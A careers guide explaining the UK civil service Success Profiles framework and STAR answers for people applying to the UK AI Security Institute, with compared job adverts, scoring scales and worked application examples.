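# Success Profiles and STAR answers in applications to the UK AI Security Institute

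## How the institute hires, and which of its jobs assess behaviours

The UK civil service assesses job applicants using a framework called Success Profiles. It suggests that candidates describe examples of their past work in the order Situation, Task, Action, Result (STAR). Few machine-learning researchers come across either until they apply to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a research institute inside a government department, so it hires under civil service rules, and a researcher with a good publication record can do badly because they don't know what the selectors are marking.

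The UK government launched AISI in 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff study what the most advanced AI models can do and how they might cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyber attack or build a biological weapon, or by escaping human control. According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff get access to several of these models before release. AISI also employs policy analysts, strategists and operations staff, and it selects them differently from its researchers.

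The civil service recruits on merit through fair and open competition. In *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026), Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, traced this principle to an 1854 report by Northcote and Trevelyan, who wanted examinations to replace appointment through personal connections. The Civil Service Commission sets the rules. In the Commission's *Baroness Gisela Stuart and Atul Devani discuss recruitment and leadership* (2025), its head, Gisela Stuart, compared its part in senior recruitment to a referee's. Departments decide their own recruitment practices and procedures, as the government whip Anderson told Parliament in *Senior Civil Servants* (2026). This helps explain why two AISI vacancies can look so different.

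Selectors work from published criteria. When AISI advertised for a Research Scientist in April 2026, it said that the person specification contained all the selection criteria for the interview process. A famous paper or a friend on the team should therefore help a candidate only as far as the application connects it to those criteria. Candidates who think AISI has broken the recruitment principles can complain to DSIT and then to the Commission.

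### The five elements

A Success Profile can draw on five elements. The definitions below follow the civil service's main guidance page on GOV.UK, *Success Profiles*.

- Behaviours are the things people do that make them effective in a job. The civil service has a fixed set of them, with names such as Making Effective Decisions, and describes each one separately for each grade, or level of seniority.
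- Strengths are the things a person does regularly, does well and finds motivating.
- Ability is the aptitude or potential to perform to the standard that the job requires. Selectors may use an online test or an assessment centre to measure it.
- Experience is knowledge or mastery of a subject or activity that comes from having been involved in it or exposed to it.
- Technical means "the demonstration of specific professional skills, knowledge or qualifications".

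*Success Profiles: Candidate overview* (2025), the GOV.UK guide for applicants, gives the definition of behaviours twice, once in its proper place and once beside "technical". The second is almost certainly an editing mistake. A researcher who relied on it would prepare examples of their conduct at work for an assessment of professional skill.

A vacancy does not have to use all five elements, and the AISI adverts that use the framework use two or three. Each of these adverts lists its elements under the heading "Selection process details", in a line that begins "This vacancy is using Success Profiles". It is the first line to look for, because it determines most of the preparation.

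### Six adverts compared

Six AISI vacancies from December 2025 to September 2026 show how the choice varies. Three are for research posts: the Research Scientist; a Cyber Security Researcher, also advertised in April 2026; and the *Misuse Red Team*, for scientists and engineers who attack the safeguards of AI models to find their weaknesses. AISI published the red-team vacancy on its own job board, with a deadline of 30 September 2026. The other three are for the *Strategy Lead*, who advises ministers; the *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, who runs a small team of analysts; and the *People Adviser*, a junior human resources post.

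| Role | Elements assessed | Written material | Stages after the sift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scientist, April 2026 | Experience; technical skills | CV and personal statement | Interview on experience |
| Cyber Security Researcher, April 2026 | Experience; technical skills | CV and personal statement | Interview on experience |
| Misuse Red Team, September 2026 | None named | CV with an online form | Some or all of: initial assessment, screening call, research interview, technical assessment, behavioural interview, final interview |
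| Strategy Lead, March 2026 | Behaviours (Seeing the Big Picture, Making Effective Decisions, Communicating and Influencing); experience | CV and personal statement of up to 750 words | Screening interview; briefing task and behaviours interview; conversation with leadership |
| AI Risk Analysis Lead, February 2026 | Behaviours (Seeing the Big Picture, Leadership, Making Effective Decisions); experience | CV and personal statement of up to 500 words | Screening interview; written exercise; behavioural interview; interview for senior sign-off |
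| People Adviser, December 2025 | Behaviours (Managing a Quality Service, Delivering at Pace, Communicating and Influencing); strengths; experience | CV and personal statement of up to 500 words | Screening interview; presentation with behaviours and strengths questions; senior panel |

The six adverts are a small sample, but in them AISI named three behaviours for each of the strategy, risk and human resources posts and none for any of the research posts. Only the People Adviser advert includes strengths, and none of the six includes ability.

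AISI's two April research adverts have a "technical skills" heading, but the only text under it is a sentence saying that an interview would assess candidates' experience in relation to the role. The adverts set out the requirements as essential criteria, which AISI's talent team uses in the sift (the scoring of written applications to make a shortlist). The Research Scientist advert has seven, including evidence of research excellence, such as peer-reviewed papers or technical reports, and a demonstrated ability to design and carry out original projects.

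Three of the seven, though, involve collaboration or communication: working with engineers to turn research ideas into experiments, explaining technical work to varied audiences, and contributing to a multidisciplinary team. The Cyber Security Researcher advert has similar requirements alongside strong Python. Research candidates assessed on "experience and technical skills" therefore still need evidence of collaboration and communication. AISI marks that evidence against the wording of the advert, whereas a Strategy Lead candidate has to satisfy the civil service's description of Communicating and Influencing.

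The Misuse Red Team vacancy is harder to classify. AISI did not mention Success Profiles in it, but included a behavioural interview among the possible stages. A behavioural interview covers how the candidate has acted in past situations, and companies run them too. Since AISI named no behaviours, the interviewers probably ask about past conduct in general and don't use the civil service's list. This is a guess, and a candidate who reaches that stage can reasonably ask the recruiter.

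Research candidates will probably also face more stages than the single interview in the April adverts. AISI says on its careers page that hiring for technical roles usually involves a CV and short written statement, one or two skills assessments (such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test), and two to four interviews. The red-team advert suggests that the last interview is normally with senior leaders.

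A technical researcher interested in the strategy or risk posts should read the essential criteria before worrying about behaviours. For the Strategy Lead, AISI wanted a "seasoned Whitehall operator" who deeply understood how central government works and had advised ministers or senior officials. For the AI Risk Analysis Lead, it wanted someone with a background in risk analysis or intelligence assessment who had worked closely with the national security community. Someone who has only worked in a university or company laboratory would probably not meet these criteria, however well they presented their examples.

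The AI Risk Analysis Lead post is at Grade 7, a middle-management level, and the grade sets how demanding the behaviour descriptions are. Instead of a single grade, the April research adverts each cover three of AISI's own levels, with total pay from £85,000 to £135,000. A member of the talent team explains during the process how AISI decides which level a candidate fits.

In all five adverts that use Success Profiles, AISI asks for a CV and a personal statement, a single text showing how the candidate meets the criteria. It does not mention separate behaviour statements, which are short written examples of one named behaviour each. Applicants could still need to provide them, because AISI says in all five adverts that the application form has further details, and the civil service warns in its candidate overview that a form may require examples of behaviours. It is therefore sensible to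 open the form before drafting anything.

For the strategy, risk and human resources posts, AISI reserved the right to sift on the CV alone, without reading the statement, if a large number of people applied, so the CV deserves more care than a researcher might give it. AISI gives feedback only to candidates who attend an interview or assessment, not to those who fail the sift. Candidates who do well at interview but don't get the job may go on a reserve list for 12 months, and AISI may offer them a similar post, sometimes at a lower grade.

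These vacancies have closed. On 23 November 2026, AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles and only one post, for a Workplace Technology Engineer in business operations. The comparison is a guide to what AISI has tended to assess, but the next advert may differ.

### Whether AISI expects STAR answers

AISI has given candidates seemingly contradictory instructions about STAR. On its careers page, AISI says that interviews for non-technical roles follow civil service requirements but that "we do not require answering in STAR or other rigid formats". It recommends that people prepare to talk about their past career and how they would approach the problems they would face in the job. Yet in its advert for Strategy Lead, a non-technical role, AISI told candidates to prepare examples for the behaviours interview "using the STAR method".

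The advert and the careers page are more or less compatible. A candidate can prepare an example in STAR order, to check that it has a setting, a task, an action and an outcome, and still answer in ordinary conversation. AISI's practice may also have changed, as the advert dates from March 2026 and the careers page still had its more relaxed wording in late November. Or different teams within AISI may have different habits.

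Whichever explanation is right, a vacancy's own advert is a better guide to that job than a general page covering every non-technical job, and the interview invitation is likely to be more specific still. If neither mentions STAR, candidates can fall back on the civil service's candidate overview, which advises applicants to "consider using" the method in application forms and supporting statements. The careers page has no equivalent statement about STAR for technical roles, so a research candidate has no reason to think that AISI either demands the format or dislikes it.

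### Visas, nationality and vetting

AISI's adverts differ on nationality and visas, so an overseas researcher who reads only one could wrongly rule themselves out. On its careers page, AISI says that it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while people in non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. But in the April adverts for a Research Scientist and a Cyber Security Researcher, DSIT said that it could not sponsor visas through the campaign, and it applied the standard nationality rules. Five months later, in the Misuse Red Team advert, AISI said that it might be able to offer roles to applicants of any nationality, and encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet those rules.

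So the terms depend on the route as well as the job. A researcher who needs a visa and finds a vacancy with the standard civil service wording should check AISI's own job board for a similar post and write to the recruitment contact before giving up.

The eligibility rules for non-technical posts are stricter than the careers page might suggest. The page lists Commonwealth citizenship as one way to meet the nationality requirements, but the Strategy Lead advert specifies Commonwealth nationals "who have the right to work in the UK", and DSIT offered no sponsorship. A Canadian or Indian citizen who did not already have that right would therefore meet the nationality rule as the careers page states it but be unable to take the job.

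Security vetting can exclude people too, mainly through residency. AISI says the two middle levels, Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more. The Strategy Lead needed Security Clearance and the AI Risk Analysis Lead needed Developed Vetting. The red-team post required only the baseline check, but AISI strongly preferred people eligible for the Counter Terrorism Check, a preference that would count against a researcher who had just moved to the UK.

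### The plan to scrap Success Profiles

On 17 July 2026 Romeo announced in an email to all civil servants that the civil service would start its recruitment reforms by scrapping Success Profiles and "introducing a new model that emphasises skills and expertise". The decision followed a review. The Cabinet Office minister Kaur (2026), in *Senior Civil Servants*, had told Parliament on 2 March that the government was examining the framework and considering which attributes to select for.

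*Civil service recruitment* (Markson, 2026) recounts that the civil service introduced Success Profiles in 2018 to replace an earlier competency framework. Rupert McNeil, then the civil service's chief people officer, argued that it would keep up with the science of selection and give a more rounded view of candidates. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has criticised the profiles as "opaque and confusing to outsiders" and argued for a system that tests more robustly whether applicants have the skills they claim. A Cabinet Office source quoted in PoliticsHome's *Government To Overhaul Civil Service Recruitment* (2026) said that Romeo considered the current rules often too limiting and poor at attracting talent from the private sector.

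The complaint about outsiders is partly justified at AISI. A machine-learning researcher applying for the Strategy Lead post would have to learn what the civil service means by Seeing the Big Picture, which is hard to guess from the phrase alone. The complaint applies much less to the research posts, whose essential criteria are written in the ordinary language of the field.

The government's timetable for the new recruitment model is vague. Markson reported no start date in July, only a promise of further changes "over the coming months", and the Cabinet Office source told PoliticsHome that officials were still developing the model. On 17 November 2026, a week after Romeo gave a public lecture on civil service reform, the GOV.UK guidance still presented Success Profiles as the framework in use. According to Civil Service World's *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings* (2026),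 Romeo is leading a review of the organisation, performance and transformation of the whole civil service that aims to report in early 2027, but that is not a start date for the new recruitment model.

Until Success Profiles are replaced, candidates should prepare for whichever elements their advert names, and should ask AISI what it will assess if the advert doesn't mention Success Profiles. The change will probably matter more to applicants for strategy and operations jobs, who would lose a familiar list of behaviours, than to researchers, whom AISI already assesses on something close to skills and expertise. Scrapping Success Profiles would not by itself remove the requirement to appoint on merit through fair and open competition, which comes from the Civil Service Commission's recruitment principles.

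## What a behaviour is and how assessors mark it

The Civil Service (2018) defines nine behaviours in *Success Profiles: Civil Service Behaviours*:

- Seeing the Big Picture: understanding how a job supports the organisation's objectives and wider civil service priorities, and working in the national interest.
- Changing and Improving: looking for useful changes and reviewing how work gets done, partly by giving and seeking feedback.
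- Making Effective Decisions: using evidence and knowledge to reach sound decisions, after weighing the alternatives and risks.
- Leadership: showing pride in public service, engaging others in a shared vision, and treating people fairly.
- Communicating and Influencing: conveying purpose and direction clearly and honestly, while respecting other people's needs and opinions.
- Working Together: building partnerships inside and outside the organisation, and sharing information and support.
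- Developing Self and Others: continuing to learn, and helping colleagues and the organisation to do the same.
- Managing a Quality Service: delivering a service expertly and efficiently for customers with different needs.
- Delivering at Pace: taking responsibility for good results on time.

Beyond these headline definitions, each behaviour has a paragraph-long description for each of six levels, from administrative staff to directors general. Candidates should prepare from the description for the level of the job they are applying for, but an example does not have to cover every part of it.

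Recruiting managers choose the behaviours that matter most for the job. The Civil Service's *Application of Success Profile Guides during delegated grade (EO-Grade 6) recruitment* (2020), guidance for managers hiring human resources staff, recommends a maximum of four. AISI's adverts for strategy, risk and human resources posts list no more than four.

### The behaviours AISI names most

Three behaviours each appear in two of those AISI adverts: Seeing the Big Picture, Making Effective Decisions, and Communicating and Influencing. In the Strategy Lead advert, AISI added its own short explanation of each, which is worth reading alongside the official Grade 7 description.

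AISI explains Seeing the Big Picture as "understanding how your work fits into wider government objectives". At Grade 7, the official description includes following political, economic and technological developments, taking a government-wide view, and talking to senior leaders to influence future strategy. A good example would show the candidate changing their own work because of a wider need, such as postponing a planned paper to run tests a regulator needed before a deadline. Researchers can easily misread the behaviour's name as an invitation to discuss where AI is heading, which would make a weaker answer.

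Making Effective Decisions is probably the easiest of the three for a researcher. AISI explains it as "using sound judgement on complex and sensitive issues", and the Grade 7 description includes interpreting data from several sources and drawing reasonable conclusions from incomplete evidence. Most research projects involve choices like that. Researchers tend to leave out the rest of the description, which is finding out what other people need from the decision and inviting them to challenge it.

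AISI explains Communicating and Influencing more narrowly than the official Grade 7 description does. AISI wants evidence of "engaging effectively with senior stakeholders", whereas the official description covers explaining complex issues simply, delivering difficult messages, staying open-minded, and checking whether the communication worked. A well-received conference talk would show clear explanation but perhaps no influence. Persuading a sceptical research director to delay a release would show both and fit AISI's wording.

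### What a higher grade adds

The table compares the description of Making Effective Decisions for an Executive Officer (EO), a junior grade, with the shared description for Grades 7 and 6.

| Part of the decision | Executive Officer | Grades 7 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Analyse information and research further | Interpret data from various sources; reach reasonable conclusions from complex and sometimes incomplete evidence |
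| Other people | Ask relevant people for advice when unsure | Clarify what stakeholders need before deciding; encourage new suggestions and challenge |
| Options | Show that all options, costs, risks and wider implications have had consideration | Find the best option by identifying positives, negatives, risks and implications |
| Responsibility | Take responsibility for fair, effective and timely decisions | Make sure the decision happens at the right level, without unnecessary bureaucracy |
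| Doubt and opposition | No mention | Decide confidently even when details are unclear or the decision is unpopular |

Suppose a researcher finds that some questions in a benchmark were in a model's training data. The researcher checks how many, asks a supervisor for advice, removes them and writes a clear note explaining why. That is a good EO example. A Grade 7 example might involve the same problem a week before publication, when the contamination is only partly measured and colleagues want to keep the headline result. The researcher asks the people who will use the result what they need it for, hears the objections, and decides to publish a narrower claim. The technical finding is the same, but the Grade 7 researcher had to decide with less information and against resistance.

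A candidate therefore needs to know the grade before choosing examples. Adverts on the government's Civil Service Jobs website normally list it, but copies on other sites may not, and the candidate may then have to infer it from the text and pay. In the AI Risk Analysis Lead advert, AISI referred to an "experienced G7 team leader" who would manage Senior Executive Officers, the grade below. The copy of the Strategy Lead advert on the same jobs site gives no grade, but it has the same maximum salary, £64,995, so the post is probably also Grade 7. The recruitment contact can confirm the grade.

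AISI's technical staff are on a separate pay scale, with levels numbered 3 to 7 that are easy to confuse with the levels in the official behaviours document. Level 4 in that document means Grades 7 and 6, while level 4 on AISI's technical scale means a package of £85,000 to £95,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. The level 4 behaviour descriptions are therefore not a guide to what AISI expects of a researcher applying at its level 4. That applicant will probably not need the descriptions, since the research adverts name no behaviours.

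### One research project under four elements

"I built an evaluation suite to test whether AI models can help someone carry out a cyber attack" could be evidence of a behaviour, experience, a technical skill or a strength, depending on what the candidate says next.

To show experience, meaning what they have done and know about, the candidate might say that they designed the suite's 60 tasks, ran them on five models and published the results. The Civil Service says on its careers website that it looks at how people performed in a field, not how long they spent in it. "Three years in model evaluation" is therefore weaker than a description of what the candidate produced in that time.

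When assessors mark a technical skill, they judge whether the candidate can do this kind of work to the required standard. The candidate might explain how they stopped models from finding the answers online, or how they estimated the uncertainty in the scores. Assessors can also test the skill directly by giving the candidate a flawed evaluation to repair.

For a behaviour, the candidate needs to describe one situation and how they acted in it. For Making Effective Decisions, they might describe dropping a third of the tasks when human experts disagreed about the correct answers. For Working Together, they could describe how they got security specialists in another organisation to share realistic test cases. Both stories would leave out most of the engineering.

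The suite is evidence of a strength only if the candidate also enjoys this kind of work and does it often. Someone who built it competently and was relieved to hand it over has the experience and skill, but building evaluations is not one of their strengths.

Experience and behaviour are the hardest elements to tell apart, because both can involve a story about past work. In practice, assessors compare the story with the advert's essential criteria when they mark experience, and with the grade description when they mark behaviour.

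### Hard cases

A behaviour is something a person did, so a single-author paper, which is an achievement, proves little by itself. The work behind it may still contain a good example. An author who abandoned a promising method after checking it against two rival explanations has made an effective decision, particularly if they first asked critics to challenge their reasoning. The same paper would be a poor choice for Working Together or Leadership unless other people played a real part in the work.

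The official definition of behaviours refers to actions that "result in effective performance", and a person can act effectively on a project that fails. The Grade 7 description of Changing and Improving includes spotting early signs that things are going wrong and responding promptly, which suits a researcher who stopped a doomed experiment and saved the remaining computing budget. A recruiter at HMRC, the UK tax authority, told an applicant that examples need not sound perfect and can include difficulties, as long as the applicant explains how they overcame them. An example in which the candidate learned from a failure but nothing changed afterwards would be riskier.

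When a result belongs mainly to a team, the candidate can use it but should claim only their own part. The HMRC recruiter stressed personal actions, the thinking behind them and the difference they made. If the candidate was one of 20 authors on a paper, an assessor can't mark "we found a serious vulnerability" because it doesn't show what the candidate did. Assessors can credit a smaller claim such as "I noticed that two groups were testing different versions of the model, and got them to agree on one". This also applies to Leadership, where the candidate's action may be getting other people to act.

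Applicants can use examples from outside work. The civil service allows volunteering and hobbies, and Registers of Scotland's *Behaviours*, a guide from the body that keeps Scotland's land registers, adds academia, which would include a PhD. The more common difficulty is finding an example that matches the grade. Organising a weekly reading group probably won't show Leadership at Grade 7, but chairing a volunteer-run conference through a dispute over funding might. A PhD student applying for a Grade 7 post should look for times when other people depended on their decision, which may mean writing about a shared dataset rather than the thesis.

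### The rating scale

Civil service assessors normally score each behaviour from 1 to 7. The Civil Service's 2020 guidance uses the same scale for experience and technical skills, and a four-point scale for strengths. The usual labels for the seven points are:

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not demonstrated |
| 2 | Minimal demonstration |
| 3 | Moderate demonstration |
| 4 | Acceptable demonstration |
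| 5 | Good demonstration |
| 6 | Strong demonstration |
| 7 | Outstanding demonstration |

A score of 4 means the assessor found adequate positive evidence and nothing negative enough to cause concern. A score of 3 means they found some positive and some negative evidence, for example if a candidate describes a sound decision but mentions ignoring everyone who objected. A score of 6 or 7 requires evidence beyond what is expected at the grade, so the same answer could score 6 at EO and 3 at Grade 7.

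The HMRC recruiter gave the base pass mark as 4 and said that very few people score 7, although the team marks several thousand interviews a month. A 4 may not be enough, because under the 2020 guidance managers can move the benchmark for the next stage according to the quality of the applications and the number of jobs. If a campaign attracts a lot of applicants, managers can sift on one lead criterion or group them by whether they meet all, some or none of the criteria.

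At interview, each panel member scores independently. The panel can then discuss large differences, and members may change their scores or keep them. The final score is the arithmetic average, so scores of 5, 4 and 3 would give a 4, even if one assessor thought the answer was good and another thought it fell short.

AISI may do this differently. Its adverts mention a "minimum benchmark" without giving a number, and departments vary. The Department for Business and Trade scores technical skills for its digital roles out of three, according to its *The Civil Service recruitment process, explained* (2022, updated July 2026). The 2020 guidance is for human resources jobs, so it fits AISI's People Adviser post best. For the other posts, it is reasonable to assume a seven-point scale with a pass mark of 4, and a candidate can check with the recruiter.

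An applicant with plenty of customer service experience told the HMRC recruiter that they had scored 7 overall, with marks of 2, 3 and 2 for three behaviours. The recruiter explained that each behaviour has key points the answer needs to demonstrate, and that marks depend on showing them through the applicant's own actions.

A strong researcher could fail in the same way. Suppose a panel asks about Communicating and Influencing, and the candidate describes finding a flaw in a leading AI model's safeguards, which the company fixed within a day. The story is impressive, but nearly all of it concerns the discovery, so the panel learns little about how the candidate communicates and might score it 2 or 3. The candidate could do much better with the same event by describing how they convinced a doubtful product manager that the flaw was urgent, what they left out of the explanation, and how they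 checked that the manager had understood. *Success Profiles*, the civil service's guide for applicants, warns candidates not to assume that the recruiting manager will understand the situation they faced, which matters more when the situation is technical.

### Whether marking behaviours is a good way to hire

The Institute for Government's argument for testing skills more robustly is persuasive here, because a panel marking behaviours hears a candidate's own account of events and usually cannot check it. A candidate who describes a modest achievement well may outscore one who did more but describes it badly. If a job involves writing advice for ministers, asking candidates to write some gives more direct evidence than asking about a time they did. AISI already does this for the Strategy Lead, alongside the behaviours interview, so the criticism applies less to AISI than to a department that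 relies on examples alone.

Critics also complain that the system rewards people who know the format. The HMRC exchange gives this some support, since an experienced applicant had scored badly and did not know why. Anyone can study the public descriptions, but serving civil servants also have colleagues who have sat on panels and can read a draft. Some of the wording also favours insiders. The headline definition of Leadership begins with "pride and passion for public service", which is an odd requirement for an applicant coming from a long career at a software company.

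The main argument for using behaviours is that common criteria limit what assessors can reward. DBT defends behaviours as a fair and consistent way to assess people that looks beyond the CV. Without published criteria, a panel could more easily favour candidates from a famous laboratory or those who resemble its members, and outsiders would know even less about what it wanted. The civil service also analysed the results of interviews that combined several elements. Its 2020 guidance reported, without giving figures, that on the whole these interviews had no adverse impact on groups with protected characteristics such as sex or race, provided that assessors use the methods consistently and have training or follow the official guidance.

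Research supports structured interviews more clearly than it supports the behaviours themselves. In a structured interview, candidates face the same or similar questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of studies comparing selection scores with later job performance. It estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Structured interviews had a higher correlation than any other common selection method, although 0.42 leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

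Those figures are averages over many employers and kinds of question, so they don't show that the civil service's nine behaviours are the right things to ask about. They don't count against the Institute for Government either, because Sackett and colleagues put tests of job knowledge at 0.40, almost level with structured interviews, and work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, at 0.33. The best-supported approach is probably to combine a practical task with a structured interview. If the civil service's replacement for Success Profiles adds more skills tests, it should keep the common questions and scoring, which are better supported by evidence than the list of behaviours.

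## Writing a personal statement and a STAR example

A good example can still earn few marks because of how it is written. *Hints and tips on Behaviour examples* (2024), published by Wilton Park, a Foreign Office agency that hosts policy conferences, warns applicants that the sift panel can assess only what they have written and cannot infer the rest. Researchers have to adjust to this because they are used to readers who fill in the gaps.

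### What each part of STAR has to tell the assessor

The Situation explains what was happening and why it mattered. An assessor from outside the field should be able to tell what would have gone wrong if nobody had acted. A few words on what a benchmark measures might help them see this, but its name alone doesn't.

The Task is what the candidate personally had to achieve or decide. It is often a single sentence, and people tend to leave it out because it seems obvious. Without it, the assessor can't tell whether the candidate was in charge or was helping the person in charge.

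The Action covers what the candidate did, how they did it and why. Government Communications' *Civil Service recruitment top tips for candidates* (2024) suggests constantly asking "so what?" while drafting. A candidate who has written "I repeated 80 of the tests" could answer that question by adding "because repeating all 400 would have made us miss the deadline". DCMS (2023), the culture department, tells applicants not to use "we" or "my team" too much.

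The Result is what changed. Government Communications advises linking it to the situation, so an example that starts with a low number should end with the new number. If nothing in the example can be counted, the result might be a decision that someone else made because of the work. *Application guidance* from HMICFRS, the police and fire inspectorate, allows less successful outcomes if the applicant can show what they learned and how they would avoid the same errors.

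Civil Service Careers' *Tips and guidance for applying*, written for scientists, engineers and researchers from outside government, gives 250 words as the usual length of a behaviour statement. Government Communications gives the same figure and recommends using all of it. Neither source says how to divide the words, but gaskyk (2021), a government data scientist who has also recruited others, says the Action should be the main part because the Situation and Task reveal little about the candidate. A sensible split is about 50 words for the Situation and Task together, 150 for the Action and 50 for the Result.

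Some people prefer CAR (Context, Action, Result), which merges the first two parts. Wilton Park and Civil Service Careers both accept it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher works for an organisation that tests AI models for clients. Ten days before a report is due, the researcher finds that a scoring script has marked 32 of the 400 test runs as passes when they had failed. The true pass rate is 33%, not 41%. The researcher can delay the report and rerun everything, drop the result, or rerun only the affected part.

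The left-hand column below is a weak draft for Making Effective Decisions, with one sentence in each row.

| Weak draft | Why it would score low |
|---|---|
| We were evaluating a frontier model on an agentic CTF suite, with pass@1 scoring over 400 rollouts. | Few assessors outside the field would understand this, and it doesn't say who needed the result or when. |
| During QA we noticed that the grader's regex was matching flag strings in error messages. | The sentence explains the bug. "We noticed" hides the fact that the candidate found it. |
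| We patched the grader to parse only the final submission and added unit tests. | This is evidence of technical skill, which the assessor isn't marking here. |
| We decided to do a partial rerun. | This is the only decision in the draft. The assessor can't see the alternatives, the reasons or whether the candidate had any say. |
| We reran the affected tasks with the same settings and computed bootstrap confidence intervals. | More method. It uses up words that could have covered risks or other people's views. |
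| The corrected result went into the report, which was well received. | The draft never gives the two pass rates, so the assessor can't tell how serious the error was. "Well received" could describe almost any report. |

An assessor might give this draft a 2 out of 7 for the behaviour, because only one short sentence is evidence of it. The draft does describe a real bug and a competent repair, which another researcher might admire.

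Here is a stronger draft of the same event, at 245 words:

> Ten days before a report was due, I found that our scoring program had counted 32 failures as successes in 400 tests of whether an AI model could hack into computers. The success rate was about 33%, not 41%. As lead analyst, I had to decide what to tell our client. Some records were incomplete, so I could not simply correct the score. I first asked the client what they needed. They would choose security measures the day after the deadline, so a late report would be useless. I then compared three options. Repeating all 400 tests would be safest but would make us two weeks late. Leaving the result out would be quick but would remove the client's main evidence. Repeating only the 80 tests of the type affected would take three days but might miss errors elsewhere. I preferred to repeat the 80 tests and asked two colleagues to challenge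 this. One doubted the other 320 scores, so I checked 50 of them by hand and found no errors. A senior colleague wanted to keep 41% because we had already presented it. I refused because the client would be relying on a false figure, and I told the client that day to expect a lower one. We delivered on time. The repeated tests confirmed 33%, and the client used that figure to choose their security measures. I also introduced a hand check of 20 scores before every report, which caught another error two months later.

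The bug now takes up part of one sentence. Most of the rest matches something in the Grade 7 description: finding out what the client needed, weighing options, inviting challenge, working from incomplete records and holding to an unpopular decision. The draft doesn't use the official wording and doesn't need to, because an assessor can recognise a challenge without being told that the candidate "encouraged challenge from others".

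A more junior researcher may not have had the authority to refuse a senior colleague. This matters less at the grades just below Grade 7 (Higher and Senior Executive Officer), where the Civil Service description of this behaviour includes understanding one's own level of responsibility and presenting strong recommendations. At those grades the candidate could truthfully write "I recommended repeating the 80 tests, and my manager agreed" and keep the comparison of options.

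### The same event for Communicating and Influencing

If the advert names Communicating and Influencing, the first two sentences can stay as they are. The comparison of options and the hand check of 50 scores have to go, because they show how the candidate reached a decision and not how they explained it to anyone. These are the main changes:

| Making Effective Decisions | Communicating and Influencing |
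|---|---|
| As lead analyst, I had to decide what to tell our client. | I had to persuade a senior colleague to give up a figure we had already presented, then explain the mistake to our client. |
| The sentences comparing three options | I decided to repeat the 80 tests of the type affected, which would take three days. |
| I refused, because the client would be relying on a false figure... | I asked why she wanted to keep the figure. She feared that a correction would make us look careless. I showed her three of the wrongly scored tests and said that the client would trust us less if they found the error themselves. She agreed to correct it. |
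| ...and told them that day to expect a lower one. | I phoned the client so that they could ask questions. I left out the programming fault and said that the model succeeded 33 times in 100, not 41. I then asked how they would explain the change to their own director, and cleared up one misunderstanding. |
| The client used that figure to choose their security measures. | The client gave their director the correct figure, and asked us to test their next model. |

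The new sentences show the candidate listening to an objection, delivering a difficult message and checking that the listener understood it. A candidate can write them only if these things happened. If the real correction was a two-line email, the event suits Making Effective Decisions, and the candidate needs a different event for communication. Using one event for both behaviours in the same application is also risky, because the assessors would learn about only ten days of the candidate's career.

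### The personal statement

AISI asks for a personal statement more often than for separate behaviour statements. Civil Service Careers says the statement is a chance to show how the candidate meets the essential criteria, not a cover letter, though it can briefly mention why the candidate is interested. Statements elsewhere in the civil service can run to 1,250 words, so AISI's limits of 500 and 750 are fairly tight. On GOV.UK, the Civil Service encourages applicants to write as close to the limit as possible, because a brief statement won't contain enough evidence to assess. DCMS advises against bullet points.

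AISI does not always ask for the same kind of cover letter. In August 2026 it advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and asked for a "short cover note" of up to 500 words, covering both the candidate's motivation for applying and what they would bring to the role.

A sensible way to start an application for a post like Research Scientist is to copy the essential criteria into a document and write the best available evidence beside each. The Home Office's *How to apply* warns that listing the criteria and claiming to have the skills is not enough. The table matches three of the seven criteria with evidence from an invented study.

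| Essential criterion | Claim without evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can design and carry out original research | I have led several original projects. | I designed a study of whether AI models give worse answers to users who seem inexperienced, ran it on six models and published it as first author. |
| Can work with engineers to turn research ideas into practical experiments | I am a strong collaborator. | The study needed 60,000 answers, more than our software could collect. I agreed with an engineer which measurements to drop, and we ran a small trial first, which exposed a flaw in my design. |
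| Has communicated research clearly to technical and non-technical audiences | I have excellent communication skills. | I presented the study at a machine-learning conference, then wrote a two-page version for a consumer charity, which used it in its advice to the public. |

One project covers all three criteria here, which saves words because the candidate introduces it only once. Each piece of evidence is a very short STAR example. Seven criteria in 500 words would leave about 70 words each, so there isn't room for much more. AISI gave no word limit in the Research Scientist advert, so candidates would have had to look for one on the application form.

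The mapping also shows which criteria lack evidence. A candidate with none for the criterion on non-technical audiences can look beyond their papers, perhaps to a briefing for a company's lawyers or a talk at a school. Desirable skills, such as supervising junior researchers, can usually go in the CV, since AISI said it would sift on the essential criteria.

For some posts AISI sets questions, and the statement has to answer them. In the Strategy Lead advert, AISI asked candidates to cover three points in 750 words:

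- how they had got things done in Whitehall and worked with other departments
- one occasion when they handled something complicated, delicate or urgent
- what attracted them to the job

A reasonable split would be 300 words for each of the first two points and 150 for the last. The example could be a full STAR answer, slightly longer than a behaviour statement. The scoring error would count as urgent, but it would be a poor choice for this job because AISI also wanted the statement to address the essential criteria. These include advising ministers or senior officials, and the scoring error involves neither. A candidate who had briefed a minister on a disputed test result could use that example to meet both the criterion and the point AISI set.

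Applicants for the AI Risk Analysis Lead job had 500 words to explain their motivation and why they met the person specification and would excel. The job had six essential criteria, so a candidate might spend 100 words on motivation and about 65 on each criterion. The motivation should be specific to the job. Most applicants presumably worry about AI risk, but fewer could say why they want to build a quarterly report on it for policymakers, which was one of the main duties.

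AISI did not ask for evidence of the named behaviours in either statement, and planned to assess them at interview. But a video on Civil Service Careers' *How to write your Personal Statement* tells applicants to include evidence of the behaviours in the advert. With so few words available, applicants can cover both by choosing examples that meet the criteria and also show a behaviour.

### Why the CV has to stand alone

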